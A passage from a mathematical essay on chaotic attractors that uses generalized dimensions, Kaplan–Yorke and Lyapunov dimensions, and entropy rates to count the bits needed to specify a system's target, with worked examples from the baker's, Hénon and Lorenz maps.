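The map cuts the square into a lower strip of height 0.1 and an upper strip of height 0.9. It squeezes both strips to a quarter of their width and stretches both to the full height of the square. The lower strip becomes a column at the left edge, and the upper strip a column at the right edge.

Suppose the starting states are spread uniformly over the square. After one step, the left column has weight 0.1 and the right column 0.9, the shares of the states that started in the lower and upper strips. The states in each column are spread evenly from bottom to top, so one tenth of each column's weight lies in the lower strip. After two steps there are four columns of width 1/16, with weights 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. After k steps there are 2^k columns of width 4^−k, and a column whose states have passed through the lower strip m times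 has weight 0.1^m · 0.9^(k−m).

Later steps move weight only within these columns, so each column's weight is its natural measure. The attractor is a Cantor set of vertical lines.

Taking k = 5 gives ε = 4^−5 = 2^−10. The square then has 1,024 × 1,024 = 2^20 boxes, so a uniform distribution over them has an entropy of 20 bits. The attractor occupies 32 columns of 1,024 boxes each. The boxes within a column have equal weight, which contributes 10 bits to the entropy at every order. The distribution over columns contributes the rest. Each step multiplies the column weights independently, so this contribution is five times the entropy of a single choice with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

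- At order 0, a choice between two columns contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The entropy is 10 + 5 · 1 = 15 bits, and the count is 20 − 15 = 5 bits.
- At order 1, the choice contributes 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. The entropy is 10 + 5 · 0.469 = 12.345 bits, and the count is 7.655 bits.
- At order 2, two visits make the same choice with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, which contributes −log₂ 0.82 = 0.286 bits. The entropy is 11.43 bits, and the count is 8.57 bits.
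- At infinite order, the more likely choice contributes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits. The entropy is 10.76 bits, and the count is 9.24 bits.

Dividing each entropy by log₂(1/ε) = 10 gives the dimension exactly, because each further factor of four in resolution adds the same amount of entropy. Weisstein's general formula for equal contraction factors gives the same values.

| Order q | D_q | Bits at ε = 2^−10 | Bits at ε = 2^−20 |
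|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (set) | 1.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 (relative entropy) | 1.23 | 7.7 | 15.3 |
| 2 (coincidence) | 1.14 | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| infinite (most visited box) | 1.08 | 9.2 | 18.5 |

The count for the set is well below the others because it gives full weight to columns the system rarely visits. The rarest of the 32 columns has a weight of 0.1^5, so a trajectory enters it about once in 100,000 steps, compared with about once in 1,000 steps for a uniform distribution.

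The relative entropy is an average over visits, and the contributions of individual visits vary widely. A visit to the heaviest column contributes log₂(0.59 · 1,024) ≈ 9.2 bits, while a visit to the least-visited column contributes about −6.6 bits.

### A set that holds most of the visits

We can also count the distribution's bits using a set. The heaviest column has 59% of the weight and the next five have 6.6% each, so six of the 32 columns hold about 92%. Taking only these six as the target gives log₂(1,024/6) ≈ 7.4 bits, which is much closer to the relative entropy than the 5 bits for the whole attractor.

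The weight becomes more concentrated at finer resolutions. After 50 steps there are about 10^15 columns, and fewer than a millionth of them hold about 94% of the weight. Farmer and colleagues consider the smallest number of boxes that together hold at least a fraction ϑ of the natural measure, and define the ϑ-capacity as the rate at which this number grows as the boxes shrink. For the baker's map with equal contraction factors, the ϑ-capacity equals D1 for every ϑ below 1 and D0 at ϑ = 1. A target that leaves out the rarest billionth of the system's visits therefore has the smaller dimension, D1.

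This works because the logarithm of a column's weight is a sum of independent contributions, one per step, like the score in a long run of biased coin tosses. The sum's average grows in proportion to the number of steps, but its typical deviation from that average grows only as the square root of that number. Nearly all visits therefore fall in columns whose weight shrinks at close to the average rate. Farmer and colleagues conjecture that typical chaotic attractors behave similarly, with the logarithms of box weights approximately following a bell curve.

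### Unequal contraction and the Hénon map

Equal weights would make all the dimensions of this baker's map equal, but only because both of its columns have the same width. Farmer and colleagues also treat the case in which the map squeezes one strip by λ_a and the other by λ_b. Let s0 and s1 be the dimensions D0 and D1 minus the 1 that the vertical direction contributes, and let the strips have weights α and β. The left column is then a copy of the entire distribution that is narrower by λ_a and has a total weight of α, and the right column is a similar copy. The entropy I(ε) of the horizontal position is the entropy of the choice of column plus the average entropy within a column:

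I(ε) = H(α) + α · I(ε/λ_a) + β · I(ε/λ_b)

Here H(α) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities α and β. Substituting I(ε) = s1 · log₂(1/ε) and cancelling the terms in log₂(1/ε) gives

s1 = H(α) / (α · log₂(1/λ_a) + β · log₂(1/λ_b))

The same reasoning for the number of occupied boxes gives λ_a^s0 + λ_b^s0 = 1. With contraction factors of 1/4 and 1/2, D0 is about 1.694. Equal weights of 1/2 give a lower D1, about 1.667, because the two columns have the same weight but different widths. D1 equals D0 only if the narrow column has a weight of about 0.382 and the wide one about 0.618.

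Farmer uses a related argument for the Hénon map, which shrinks every area by the same factor. Starting states spread uniformly over a region therefore remain uniform within its shrinking, folded image. The layers of the attractor are still not equally important, because the folds are unevenly spaced. At a fixed resolution, some visible layers contain many folds too close together to tell apart, and others contain only a few. When Farmer magnified part of the attractor until he could distinguish six layers, he found that a trajectory visited them in quite different proportions. He took this as a sign that the Hénon attractor's D1 is below its D0, although a plot at one scale cannot prove it.

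### Which dimensions survive a change of coordinates

Farmer conjectured that a smooth change of coordinates leaves D1 unchanged. The argument for box-counting dimension also works for D1 if neither the coordinate change nor its inverse stretches distances by more than a fixed factor. The image of a box then overlaps at most M boxes in the new coordinates, so the entropies in the two coordinate systems differ by at most log₂ M bits at any resolution.

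The logistic map at r = 4 shows what happens when the stretching is unbounded. In the coordinate θ, where the map becomes the tent map, the natural measure is uniform and every D_q is 1. In the original coordinate x, the density grows without limit at both ends, and the lowest box has a weight of about (2/π)√ε. Its contribution to the sum of p_i^q is of order ε^(q/2), whereas all the boxes in the middle together contribute about ε^(q−1). When q is above 2, the end boxes dominate, and

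D_q = q / (2(q − 1))

D3 is therefore 3/4 in x and 1 in θ, while D1 is 1 in both. The counts in x also differ greatly at finite resolution. At ε = 2^−10 they are 0 bits at order 0, 0.33 at order 1, about 1.1 at order 2 and about 4.3 at infinite order. The order-2 count grows to about 1.9 bits at ε = 2^−20, even though D2 is 1. The approximation with D_q ignores slow growth like this.

Ott, Withers and Yorke (1984) studied changes of variables that are differentiable except at a finite number of points, as the change from x to θ is. They found that only some of the proposed dimensions stay the same under such changes, and they suggested reserving the word "dimension" for those. This is a reason to prefer order 1 to high orders, if the count should describe the system rather than the variables we chose.

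### Strange nonchaotic attractors

In the baker's map, the set and the distribution give counts that differ by about 50%. In other systems one count grows without limit while the other stays fixed. Gröger and Jäger (2011), in *Dimensions of attractors in pinched skew products*, study a map of an angle θ, measured in turns, and a height x between 0 and 1:

(θ, x) → (θ + ρ, tanh(κx) · sin(πθ)), keeping only the fractional part of the angle

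Here ρ is irrational and κ is a positive parameter. Celso Grebogi and coworkers introduced a slight variation of this system in 1984 as a simple example of a strange nonchaotic attractor. The attractor is strange because it is not a smooth curve or surface, and nonchaotic because nearby trajectories do not separate exponentially. The angle only rotates, which preserves distances between angles, and two states with the same angle but different positive heights normally converge.

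Near the bottom edge, each step multiplies the height by about κ sin(πθ). The average logarithm of this factor is ln κ − ln 2, so if κ is above 2, the bottom edge repels trajectories on average. Almost every trajectory then approaches the graph of a function φ, which assigns one height to each angle and is positive for almost every angle. But sin(πθ) is zero at θ = 0, so every state with that angle drops to height 0 and stays there. The graph therefore touches the bottom edge at the angles ρ, 2ρ, 3ρ and so on, which come arbitrarily close to every angle.

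For large enough κ, the graph comes arbitrarily close to every state between itself and the bottom edge. Any closed target that contains the graph must include this whole region, which has positive area. Its box-counting dimension is 2, and its count in bits stays fixed as ε shrinks.

The natural measure is uniform in the angle and lies on the graph. Mingzhou Ding, Grebogi and Edward Ott found numerical evidence in 1989 that its information dimension is 1. Gröger and Jäger proved this for sufficiently large κ, provided that fractions approximate ρ poorly in a precise sense. They start with the top edge of the space, x = 1, and follow its images under the map. The nth image is a smooth curve that differs from the previous one mainly by a new dip near the angle nρ. The dips narrow exponentially, so after many steps the curve hardly changes except in a very small set of angles. Almost all of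 the graph therefore lies on countably many smooth pieces of curve, so the measure has dimension 1.

The count for the distribution therefore grows by about one bit each time ε is halved, while the count for the closed set does not grow. A trajectory enters the region well below the graph only when its angle has recently passed very close to 0. If the angle passes within δ of 0, the trajectory's height at the next step is at most πδ, and it then takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/δ) to climb back. These excursions are too rare to affect D1, but over infinite time they reach every part of the region.

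*Fractal Properties of Robust Strange Nonchaotic Attractors* describes a map of the torus whose attractor also has box-counting dimension 2 and information dimension 1. The attractor is the whole torus, so the set gets exactly 0 bits. A computed trajectory of 10,000 steps appears to lie along one-dimensional strands, and the estimated box-counting dimension approaches 2 only slowly as the trajectory gets longer. The paper warns that a value for either dimension obtained only from numerical estimates would be suspect. An observer with a limited record would therefore see a target close to a curve, which the distribution describes much better than the set does.

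### Noise as a source of resolution

Every count so far except those for smooth densities depends on ε, which we have had to choose. Random disturbances to the system itself can provide a natural scale. Suppose that after each step the state receives a random kick of typical size σ:

new state = f(old state) + σ · ξ

where ξ is a random vector whose density never exceeds some number G. The density of σξ then never exceeds G/σ^d. Whatever distribution the old state has, the density of the new state is an average of copies of the kick's density, each centred on a different f(old state), so it cannot exceed G/σ^d either. This also holds for a stationary distribution, one that the noisy rule leaves unchanged. The noisy system therefore has no singular stationary distribution, and if its states stay in a reference region of volume W, the count is at most

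d · log₂(1/σ) + log₂(G · W)

at every order and at every resolution.

A stable fixed point on a line shows how noise sets the scale. The rule is x → cx plus a bell-curve kick with standard deviation σ = 2^−10. The stationary variance v satisfies v = c²v + σ², so the stationary standard deviation is σ/√(1 − c²). Against a uniform reference of length 1, and ignoring the tiny chance of leaving it, the relative entropy is 7.7 bits if c = 0.5 and 5.1 bits if c = 0.99. A box of side 2^−10 around the point would give 10 bits. The scale depends on c as well as σ, because a system that returns slowly to its target accumulates kicks from many steps. Halving σ still adds exactly one bit in both cases.

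For a chaotic attractor, the noise blurs layers closer together than roughly σ and leaves the coarser structure nearly unchanged. This scaling argument, which is not a theorem, suggests a count of about (d − D1) · log₂(1/σ) plus a constant. For the baker's map with kicks of size 2^−10, that is about 7.7 bits, give or take the constant. At resolutions finer than σ the distribution looks flat, so each halving of ε adds d bits to both the entropy H(ε) and the uniform entropy, and the count stops growing.

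Farmer separates this external noise from observational noise, which affects an instrument's reading but not the system's motion. If external noise is the larger of the two, he writes, a finer measurement yields information about the perturbations rather than the attractor. Observational noise also sets a resolution, but that resolution depends on the instrument, so two observers of the same system could get different counts.

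If the noise kicks have a bell-curve distribution, every box in the reference region has nonzero probability. The order-0 count for the set, which depends only on which boxes have any weight, is then 0 bits for every attractor and every noise level, even for a pendulum that barely moves from rest. If the kicks have a maximum size, the system stays within some small distance of the attractor, and the order-0 count is close to the box-counting result at that distance. The relative entropy is nearly the same for both kinds of kick if they have the same typical size.

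With noise, the number of bits still depends on the number of variables. If every variable gets a kick of size σ at every step, each dummy variable adds about log₂(1/σ) bits. A dummy variable whose noise is a thousand times weaker than that of the other variables adds about 10 bits more than it would at their noise level.

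## The Kaplan–Yorke dimension: size from rates of stretching and shrinking

We could calculate the information dimension of the generalized baker's map by hand. Estimating it for the Lorenz or Hénon attractor means recording visits to ever smaller boxes, which takes very long trajectories. In 1979 James Kaplan and James Yorke proposed a formula that uses only the Lyapunov exponents. Gröger and Hunt (2013) note in *Coupled skinny baker's maps and the Kaplan-Yorke conjecture* that the result is generally easier to compute than the information dimension, especially for systems with many variables.

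### The formula

List the exponents from largest to smallest, λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ... ≥ λ_d, and add them up one at a time. Let j be the largest number of exponents whose sum is not negative. The Kaplan–Yorke dimension, also known as the Lyapunov dimension, is

D_KY = j + (λ_1 + ... + λ_j) / |λ_(j+1)|

If even the first exponent is negative, the dimension is 0. If the sum of all d exponents is not negative, it is d.

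For the Lorenz system the exponents are 0.906, 0 and −14.572. The first two add up to 0.906, and including the third makes the sum negative, so j = 2 and

D_KY = 2 + 0.906/14.572 ≈ 2.06

For the Hénon map the exponents are 0.419 and −1.623, so j = 1 and

D_KY = 1 + 0.419/1.623 ≈ 1.26

The formula also gives the right answer for simple attractors. All the exponents of a stable fixed point are negative, so its dimension is 0. A limit cycle in three dimensions has one zero exponent and two negative ones, so its dimension is 1. The two exponents of the torus map add up to zero, so its dimension is 2. Because the formula divides one exponent by another, the result doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm or the unit of time.

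### Where it comes from

Any box of starting states in the Lorenz basin with a volume of 1 shrinks to a volume of e^(−13.67t) after a time t. The dynamics press the box into a thin, folded sheet whose thickness is about e^(−14.57t), because the most negative exponent sets the rate of shrinking in the direction that shrinks fastest. The volume shrinks a little more slowly than the thickness because the sheet's area grows by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time.

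Now set ε equal to the thickness. The sheet lies close to the attractor, and at this resolution it should look much like the attractor's ε-neighbourhood, whose volume scales as ε^(3 − D). Matching the two gives

e^(−13.67t) = (e^(−14.57t))^(3 − D)

so 3 − D = 13.67/14.57 ≈ 0.94 and D ≈ 2.06. Each step of the Hénon map multiplies areas by 0.3 and thickness by about 0.197, so 0.3 = 0.197^(2 − D), which gives 2 − D ≈ 0.74 and D ≈ 1.26.

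When a system has several shrinking directions, we have to choose which thickness to use. Suppose N boxes of side ε cover the attractor. After a time t each box has become a long, thin slab, which we cut into cubes as wide as the slab's (k + 1)-th longest side. Each slab needs about one such cube for every cube-width along its k longer sides, and a single layer covers its shorter sides. If the number of boxes grows like (1/ε)^D, comparing the two counts gives

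D = k + (λ_1 + ... + λ_k) / |λ_(k+1)|

Any k for which the next exponent is negative gives a valid cover, and k = j gives the smallest dimension estimate.

This argument is not a proof, because it assumes that every box stretches at the average rates and that the slabs neither overlap nor leave wide gaps.

### Why the conjecture concerns the natural measure

As Gröger and Hunt recount, Kaplan and Yorke first conjectured that D_KY equals the box-counting dimension of the attractor for typical systems. In 1983 Farmer and colleagues, and separately Paul Frederickson, Kaplan, Ellen Yorke and James Yorke, replaced the box-counting dimension with dimensions of the natural measure. In its most common modern form, the Kaplan–Yorke conjecture states that for typical systems with a physical measure,

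D1 = D_KY

The generalized baker's map shows why the change was necessary. With the parameter values used above, the map stretches the lower strip by a factor of 10 and the upper strip by 10/9, and trajectories spend a tenth of their steps in the lower strip. In base 2 the positive exponent is therefore 0.1 · log₂ 10 + 0.9 · log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.469. Both strips shrink to a quarter of their width, so the negative exponent is −2, and

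D_KY = 1 + 0.469/2 ≈ 1.23

This exactly equals the information dimension, whereas the box-counting dimension is 1.5. The exponents are averages over time, so they describe the columns that a typical trajectory visits and leave out the rare ones that box-counting includes.

Farmer and colleagues conjectured that the box-counting dimension equals D_KY only in the rare cases when every state on the attractor has the same exponents. Most chaotic attractors contain unstable cycles whose exponents differ from the typical ones.

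### The theorem in two dimensions

Young proved the equality in 1982 for smooth invertible maps of surfaces with an SRB measure. Her result rests on a more general formula that also involves the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy h. We can divide the state space into cells and record which cell the trajectory visits at each step. The entropy of the possible records grows with their length, and h is the fastest growth rate that any division can produce.

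Consider all the states that visited the same cells as a given state during the past m steps and will visit the same cells during the next n. Since trajectories separate at the rate λ_1 going forwards, this group is only about e^(−λ_1 n) wide in the stretching direction. Trajectories separate at the rate |λ_2| going backwards, so it is about e^(−|λ_2| m) wide in the shrinking direction. If we choose n = ln(1/ε)/λ_1 and m = ln(1/ε)/|λ_2|, the group is about the size of a box of side ε. Its weight is typically about e^(−h(n + m)), and therefore

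D1 = h/λ_1 + h/|λ_2|

This holds for any ergodic measure with one positive and one negative exponent. For an SRB measure, h equals the sum of the positive exponents, which UC San Diego's *Maps, Strange Attractors, and Chaos* presents as Pesin's entropy formula. Here that sum is λ_1, so the dimension is 1 + λ_1/|λ_2|, the Kaplan–Yorke formula.

The equality can fail for other invariant measures. A distribution on an unstable cycle repeats the same record, so h = 0 and D1 = 0, but its largest exponent is positive, so D_KY is not zero. Gröger and Hunt use this case to explain why the conjecture is restricted to physical measures.

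The Hénon value of 1.26 at the classical parameters is conditional on the map having an SRB measure there, which no one has proved. The Lorenz system does have an SRB measure, but Young's theorem does not apply to it directly, because the surface map given by a Poincaré section is discontinuous where trajectories run into the origin.

### Partial dimensions

With more variables there can be several shrinking directions, and the entropy alone doesn't settle how the measure spreads among them. In 1985 François Ledrappier and Young gave each direction a partial dimension δ_i between 0 and 1, which describes how thickly the measure fills that direction. For maps with continuous second derivatives they proved that

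h = Σ λ_i δ_i over the stretching directions

and, by running the map backwards, that

h = Σ |λ_i| δ_i over the shrinking directions

An SRB measure is smooth along the stretching directions, so each of these has δ_i = 1 and h is the sum of the positive exponents. This sum limits how much of the shrinking directions the measure can fill, because filling one completely uses up |λ_i| of h. The total dimension is therefore largest when we fill the most weakly shrinking direction first, then the next, until h is used up partway through one of them. This gives the Kaplan–Yorke formula.

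For an SRB measure with no zero exponents, D_KY is therefore an upper limit on D1. If there is only one shrinking direction, the two are equal, because that direction alone must account for the total stretching rate. If there are more, the conjecture amounts to the claim that in typical systems the measure fills the slowest-shrinking directions first.

This argument also relies on adding the partial dimensions of the stretching and shrinking directions. Barreira, Pesin and Schmeling justified that step in 1999, in *Dimension and product structure of hyperbolic measures*. They proved that if an ergodic measure has no zero exponents, and the map's first derivatives are slightly better than continuous, then for almost every state x the weight of a ball of radius ε around x scales as ε^D. D is the same for almost every x and equals the sum of the dimensions along the stretching and shrinking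 directions. A measure that scales with the same D around almost every state is called exact dimensional, and D is its information dimension. The result had been open for about 15 years as the Eckmann–Ruelle conjecture, although according to *Hyperbolicity and recurrence in dynamical systems* Eckmann and Ruelle apparently never formulated it. *Ledrappier-Young entropy formula for $C^1$ diffeomorphisms with dominated splitting Part 2* (2026) extends the result to some measures of maps whose first derivatives are only continuous.

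Exact dimensionality means that as ε shrinks, the contribution of almost every visit to the bit count grows at the same rate of d − D bits per binary digit. The theorem does not establish that D equals D_KY.

### Two systems that ignore each other

Gröger and Hunt start from a case in which the equality fails. Their building block is the skinny baker's map, which doubles x, keeps the fractional part, and squeezes y by a factor α below 1/2:

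(x, y) → (2x, αy) if x < 1/2, and (2x − 1, αy + 1 − α) if x ≥ 1/2

Its natural measure has dimension 1 + ln 2/ln(1/α). Two independent maps of this kind, with squeezing factors α = 1/4 and α = 1/16, together form a system with four variables. Their dimensions are 1.5 and 1.25, and the dimensions of independent systems add, so the combined system has D1 = 2.75.

In base 2 the exponents of the combined system are 1, 1, −2 and −4. The first three add up to zero, so j = 3 and D_KY = 3. The two stretching directions provide 2 bits per step, exactly enough to fill the direction that shrinks by a factor of 4. But the maps do not interact, so each map's 1 bit can go only into its own shrinking direction. The partial dimensions in the shrinking directions are therefore 1/2 and 1/4, instead of the 1 and 0 implied by D_KY. At ε = 2^−10, leaving out the constant, the measure gets 12.5 bits, whereas D_KY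 would give 10.

The formula works only if stretching in one part of a system can fill the weakest shrinking direction, even when that direction is in another part. This cannot happen between two independent systems, but an interaction between them usually makes it possible. Gröger and Hunt let one map drive another by adding a function g(x, y) of the driver's state to the shrinking variable of the driven map. If the driven map shrinks less strongly than the driver, D1 = D_KY for a prevalent set of functions g. "Prevalent" is a version of "almost every" for spaces of functions. Here it means that if we add λy to any g, where y is the driver's shrinking variable, the equality holds for almost every number λ.

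The driven variable records the driver's history. If the driver squeezes by 1/16 and the driven map by 1/4, an event i steps ago appears at a scale of about 16^−i in the driver's own shrinking variable, but at about 4^−i in the driven one. At ε = 2^−10, the driven variable can therefore show five past steps, while the driver's own shows between two and three. The extra history raises D1 from 2.75 to 3.

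If we swap the two maps, the driven variable records the driver's history at a finer scale than the driver's own variable does. It adds nothing new, and Gröger and Hunt prove that D1 stays at 2.75 whatever the function g. They conjecture that the Kaplan–Yorke equality commonly fails in larger systems with coupling in only one direction, and that coupling in both directions typically restores it. So whether the counterexample is atypical depends on which systems we compare it with.

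*Analiticity of the Lyapunov exponents of perturbed toral automorphisms* (2023) raises a further doubt with two independent, slightly perturbed torus maps, which also violate the equality. If the dimension of the SRB measure changed continuously with the map, the equality would fail for every map close enough to this combined system, including maps with interaction in both directions. The dimension does not change continuously in Gröger and Hunt's maps, where an arbitrarily weak coupling can raise D1 from 2.75 to 3. But those maps are themselves discontinuous, so this doesn't settle the question for smooth maps.

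The jump in dimension matters less at a fixed resolution ε. A coupling function of size κ moves the states on the attractor by at most κ/(1 − β), where β is the squeezing factor of the driven map, so the number of bits hardly changes if κ is much smaller than ε. The new dimension describes the number of bits only at resolutions finer than the coupling.

### Variables that keep a record

The earlier remedy for dummy variables was to compare two targets so that the bits from those variables cancel. This works for a variable that resets to zero, but not for a driven variable that records the system.

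Suppose we add a variable w to the Hénon map with the rule w → cw + x. Engineers call this a linear filter, and Gröger and Hunt review work showing that filtering a chaotic signal can raise the dimension of the attractor. This adds the exponent ln c. With c = 0.1 it is −2.30, which is below both Hénon exponents, so D_KY stays at 1.26. With c = 0.6 it is −0.51, and D_KY rises to 1 + 0.419/0.511 ≈ 1.82.

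A fixed point of the map still has dimension 0 in both cases. If the Kaplan–Yorke equality holds, reaching the fixed point and reaching the attractor therefore differ by 12.6 bits at ε = 2^−10 with the short memory and 18.2 bits with the long one, although x and y move identically in the two systems. So a comparison between targets is meaningful only if the choice of variables is, even when both targets are in the same state space.

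### The largest value on the attractor

The typical exponents do not determine the dimension of the whole set, which includes regions that trajectories rarely visit. To find an upper bound on that dimension, we have to consider the worst case anywhere on the set. Kuznetsov and Leonov (2015), in *A short survey on Lyapunov dimension for finite dimensional dynamical systems*, trace the method to a theorem that Adrien Douady and Joseph Oesterlé proved in 1980.

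Cover the attractor with small balls and add up their radii, each raised to the power s. One application of the map turns a ball of radius r into an ellipsoid with half-axes σ_1 r, σ_2 r and so on, from longest to shortest. Let k be the whole-number part of s, and cover the ellipsoid with balls as wide as its (k + 1)-th axis. Apart from a constant factor, the sum for that ball becomes

σ_1 · ... · σ_k · σ_(k+1)^(s − k) · r^s

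If the product of the σ terms is below 1 at every state on the attractor, repeatedly applying the map and re-covering drives the sum towards zero. The map must be applied enough times before each re-covering for the shrinkage to outweigh the constant factor. The map carries the attractor onto itself, so each new set of balls still covers it, and the attractor's Hausdorff dimension is at most s. The condition has to hold at every state because the attractor might be thickest where the product is largest.

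Over long times, the logarithms of the axes grow at the rates of the Lyapunov exponents, and the critical value of s again becomes the Kaplan–Yorke formula, now with the exponents of individual trajectories. The largest value over all the states of an invariant set is its Lyapunov dimension. *The Lyapunov dimension formula for the global attractor of the Lorenz system* (Leonov, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2015) reports that this dimension bounds both the box-counting and Hausdorff dimensions. It also stays the same under smooth coordinate changes with smooth inverses. Some authors use "Lyapunov dimension" for the typical value and others for the largest, so Kuznetsov and Leonov ask everyone who reports such a number to state how they computed it.

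For the Lorenz system the largest value occurs at the unstable fixed point at the origin. Gennady Leonov first derived the exact formula in 2002:

largest D_KY = 3 − 2(σ + β + 1) / (σ + 1 + √((σ − 1)² + 4σρ))

At the standard parameters, the Kaplan–Yorke dimension of the Lorenz system at the origin is about 2.40. Leonov proved that no trajectory can exceed this value, without having to follow any trajectories. His proof uses a change of coordinates and an auxiliary function to show that, for any assumed dimension above this value, a weighted sum of the instantaneous stretching rates plus the function's rate of change is negative at every state. The function stays bounded along a bounded trajectory, so its rate of change averages to zero and only the stretching rates matter in the long run. Alp Eden conjectured that the maximum always occurs at a fixed point or on a cycle, as it does in the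 Lorenz system.

The formula gives the following values for three kinds of Lorenz trajectory:

| Trajectory | Lyapunov exponents | D_KY | D1 of its long-run distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.906, 0, −14.572 | 2.06 | about 2.06 |
| Resting at an outer fixed point | 0.094, 0.094, −13.855 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Resting at the origin | 11.83, −2.67, −22.83 | 2.40 | 0 |

The value 2.40 describes how fast small volumes stretch and shrink near the origin. It is not the dimension of a trajectory there, because a state at the origin never moves. The Hénon map also has a fixed point on its attractor, at about (0.63, 0.19), where the formula gives 1.35 instead of the typical 1.26.

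The bound can be far above the true dimension of the set. At ρ = 10, computed Lorenz trajectories settle at one of the two outer fixed points, so the typical value is 0. The smallest set that attracts every bounded region of starting states also contains the origin and the two curves that lead from it to the outer points, so its dimension is 1. Yet the formula for the largest value gives 2.17, because the stretching near the origin would allow a much larger set.

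The typical value, 2.06, describes the distribution and determines how fast the relative entropy of the natural measure grows as ε shrinks. The largest value, 2.40, limits the size of the whole set, including the parts that trajectories seldom visit. Strictly, the 9.4 bits in the box-counting table above are the count for the natural measure. The box-counting dimension lies between D1 and 2.40, so at ε = 2^−10 the count for the set is between about 6.0 and 9.4 bits, ignoring the constant.

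## How many bits a chaotic system gains per unit of time

The exponents in the Kaplan–Yorke formula are rates, so they also show how fast we learn a system's state as it runs. Suppose we know only that the starting state came from a distribution with a density. Over time the distribution concentrates in a smaller volume, so we know more about where the state is. The Lorenz system gains 19.7 bits per unit of time this way, but it gains them just as fast at parameter values where it isn't chaotic.

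### The entropy of a cloud of states

The entropy of a cloud with density p is

S = −∫ p log₂ p dx

If the cloud lies inside a region of volume W, its relative entropy against the uniform distribution on that region is log₂ W − S, where S is the cloud's entropy in bits. Each bit of entropy the cloud loses therefore adds one bit to the relative entropy.

Let J(x) be the factor by which one step of an invertible map changes a small volume at x. After the step, the density around that state is p(x)/J(x), because the same probability now occupies J(x) times the volume. Ruelle (1998), in *Smooth Dynamics and New Theoretical Ideas in Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, substitutes this into the formula for S and finds that one step changes the entropy by

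∫ p log₂ J dx

For the Hénon map, J is 0.3 everywhere, so the entropy falls by 1.74 bits per step whatever the shape of the cloud. For the Lorenz system, J is e^(−13.67t) after time t, so the entropy falls by 13.67 nats, or 19.7 bits, per unit of time. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

If the cloud is initially uniform over a region that the system carries into itself, the count starts at 0 and reaches 197 bits after 10 units of time and 1,972 after 100. The growth never slows, so the count has no final value that could serve as the size of the target. This agrees with the infinite relative entropy of the natural measure, which the cloud approaches.

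At a fixed resolution, the growth stops. Each step of the generalized baker's map above squeezes the columns to a quarter of their width, which adds 2 bits, while stretching removes an average of 0.469 bits, for a net gain of 1.531 bits per step. If the cloud starts out uniform, the count reaches 7.7 bits after five steps, when the columns are 2^−10 wide. An observer with that resolution sees no further change. The 7.7 and 15.3 bits in the table for the baker's map are the counts after five and ten steps.

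The Lorenz system approximately fits the same pattern. Its most negative exponent is −21.0 in bits, so at average rates a cloud as wide as the reference cube becomes thinner than 2^−10 of the cube's width after about 0.48 units of time. By that time the system, at 19.7 bits per unit of time, has gained 9.4 bits, the same figure as the one calculated from the dimension.

### The same rate for a point and a chaotic attractor

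The Lorenz system contracts volume at a rate of σ + 1 + β, which does not depend on ρ. At ρ = 0.5, every trajectory approaches the origin, the system's only fixed point. The entropy of a cloud falls by 19.7 bits per unit of time, the same as at ρ = 28.

If we rank states by their distance from the target, as in the earlier discussion of whether the system ever reaches it, the number of bits grows as the system approaches, which distinguishes the two cases.

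For ρ = 0.5 we need the exponents at the origin. Close to it, z shrinks at the rate β ≈ 2.667 on its own, and the rates for x and y solve

λ² + 11λ + 10(1 − ρ) = 0

which gives −0.475 and −10.525. The slowest direction controls the distance, which therefore shrinks like e^(−0.475t). The states at least that close fill a ball, whose volume shrinks three times as fast, at 1.425 nats or about 2.1 bits per unit of time.

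At ρ = 28 the distance to the attractor shrinks like e^(−14.57t), and the volume within a distance ε of the attractor scales as ε^(3 − D0). The system therefore gains 14.57(3 − D0) nats per unit of time. If D0 is 2.06, this is 13.67 nats, or 19.7 bits, which the Kaplan–Yorke formula makes equal to the rate of volume contraction. If D0 were at its upper limit of 2.40, the rate would be 12.6 bits.

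| | ρ = 0.5, a point | ρ = 28, chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy lost per unit of time | 19.7 bits | 19.7 bits |
| Gain when ranked by distance, per unit of time | 2.1 bits | 19.7 bits |
| Time to come within 2^−10 of the cube's side | 14.6 | 0.48 |
| Count at that moment | 30 bits | 9.4 bits |

The figures ranked by distance were calculated from the exponents, not taken from published results, and they leave out constants. The chaotic system comes within range of its target about thirty times as fast, but its target is much larger. A high rate therefore doesn't show how small the target is.

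The point's cloud loses 19.7 bits of entropy, but its distance count gains only 2.1 bits because the cloud shrinks to a needle. The needle's length falls like e^(−0.475t), and its width and thickness fall much faster. The other 17.7 bits describe the direction from which the state approaches the origin, which a ranking by distance ignores.

### Stretching and shrinking

The Lyapunov exponents of the Lorenz system are 1.31, 0 and −21.02 bits per unit of time, so stretching adds 1.31 bits of entropy in each unit and shrinking removes 21.02. For the Hénon map, stretching adds 0.60 bits per step and shrinking removes 2.34.

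The stretching makes the system unpredictable. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy h measures how unpredictable it is, as the rate at which the record of cells a trajectory visits gains information. In *The chaotic route from classical to statistical mechanics*, Costa calculates h for the logistic map by dividing the interval into a left half, L, and a right half, R. At r = 3.4 the trajectory settles into a cycle and the record reads RLRLRL, so there are only two possible records of any length and h is 0. At r = 4 all 2^n records of n steps are equally likely, so h is 1 bit per step, as for a fair coin.

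Ruelle, in *Positivity of Entropy Production in Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (1996), recalls that every ergodic measure satisfies

h ≤ sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents

The two sides can differ, as they do for a distribution on an unstable cycle. When they are equal, the equation is called Pesin's formula. Ruelle uses it to define SRB measures, and for smooth invertible maps his definition agrees with the one based on unstable manifolds. The Lorenz attractor has an SRB measure, so its unpredictability is 1.31 bits per unit of time. The Hénon map's figure of 0.60 bits per step depends on whether the map has an SRB measure at the classical parameters.

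Two observers can each distinguish the 2^30 cells of the box-counting table. The first knows nothing about the starting state and gains 9.4 bits within about half a unit of time. The second knows the starting cell exactly, so begins with 30 bits, and loses about 1.31 bits per unit of time as the possible states spread along the attractor. After about 16 units of time, they have spread over all 2^20.6 of the attractor's cells, and the second observer has 9.4 bits left, the same as the first.

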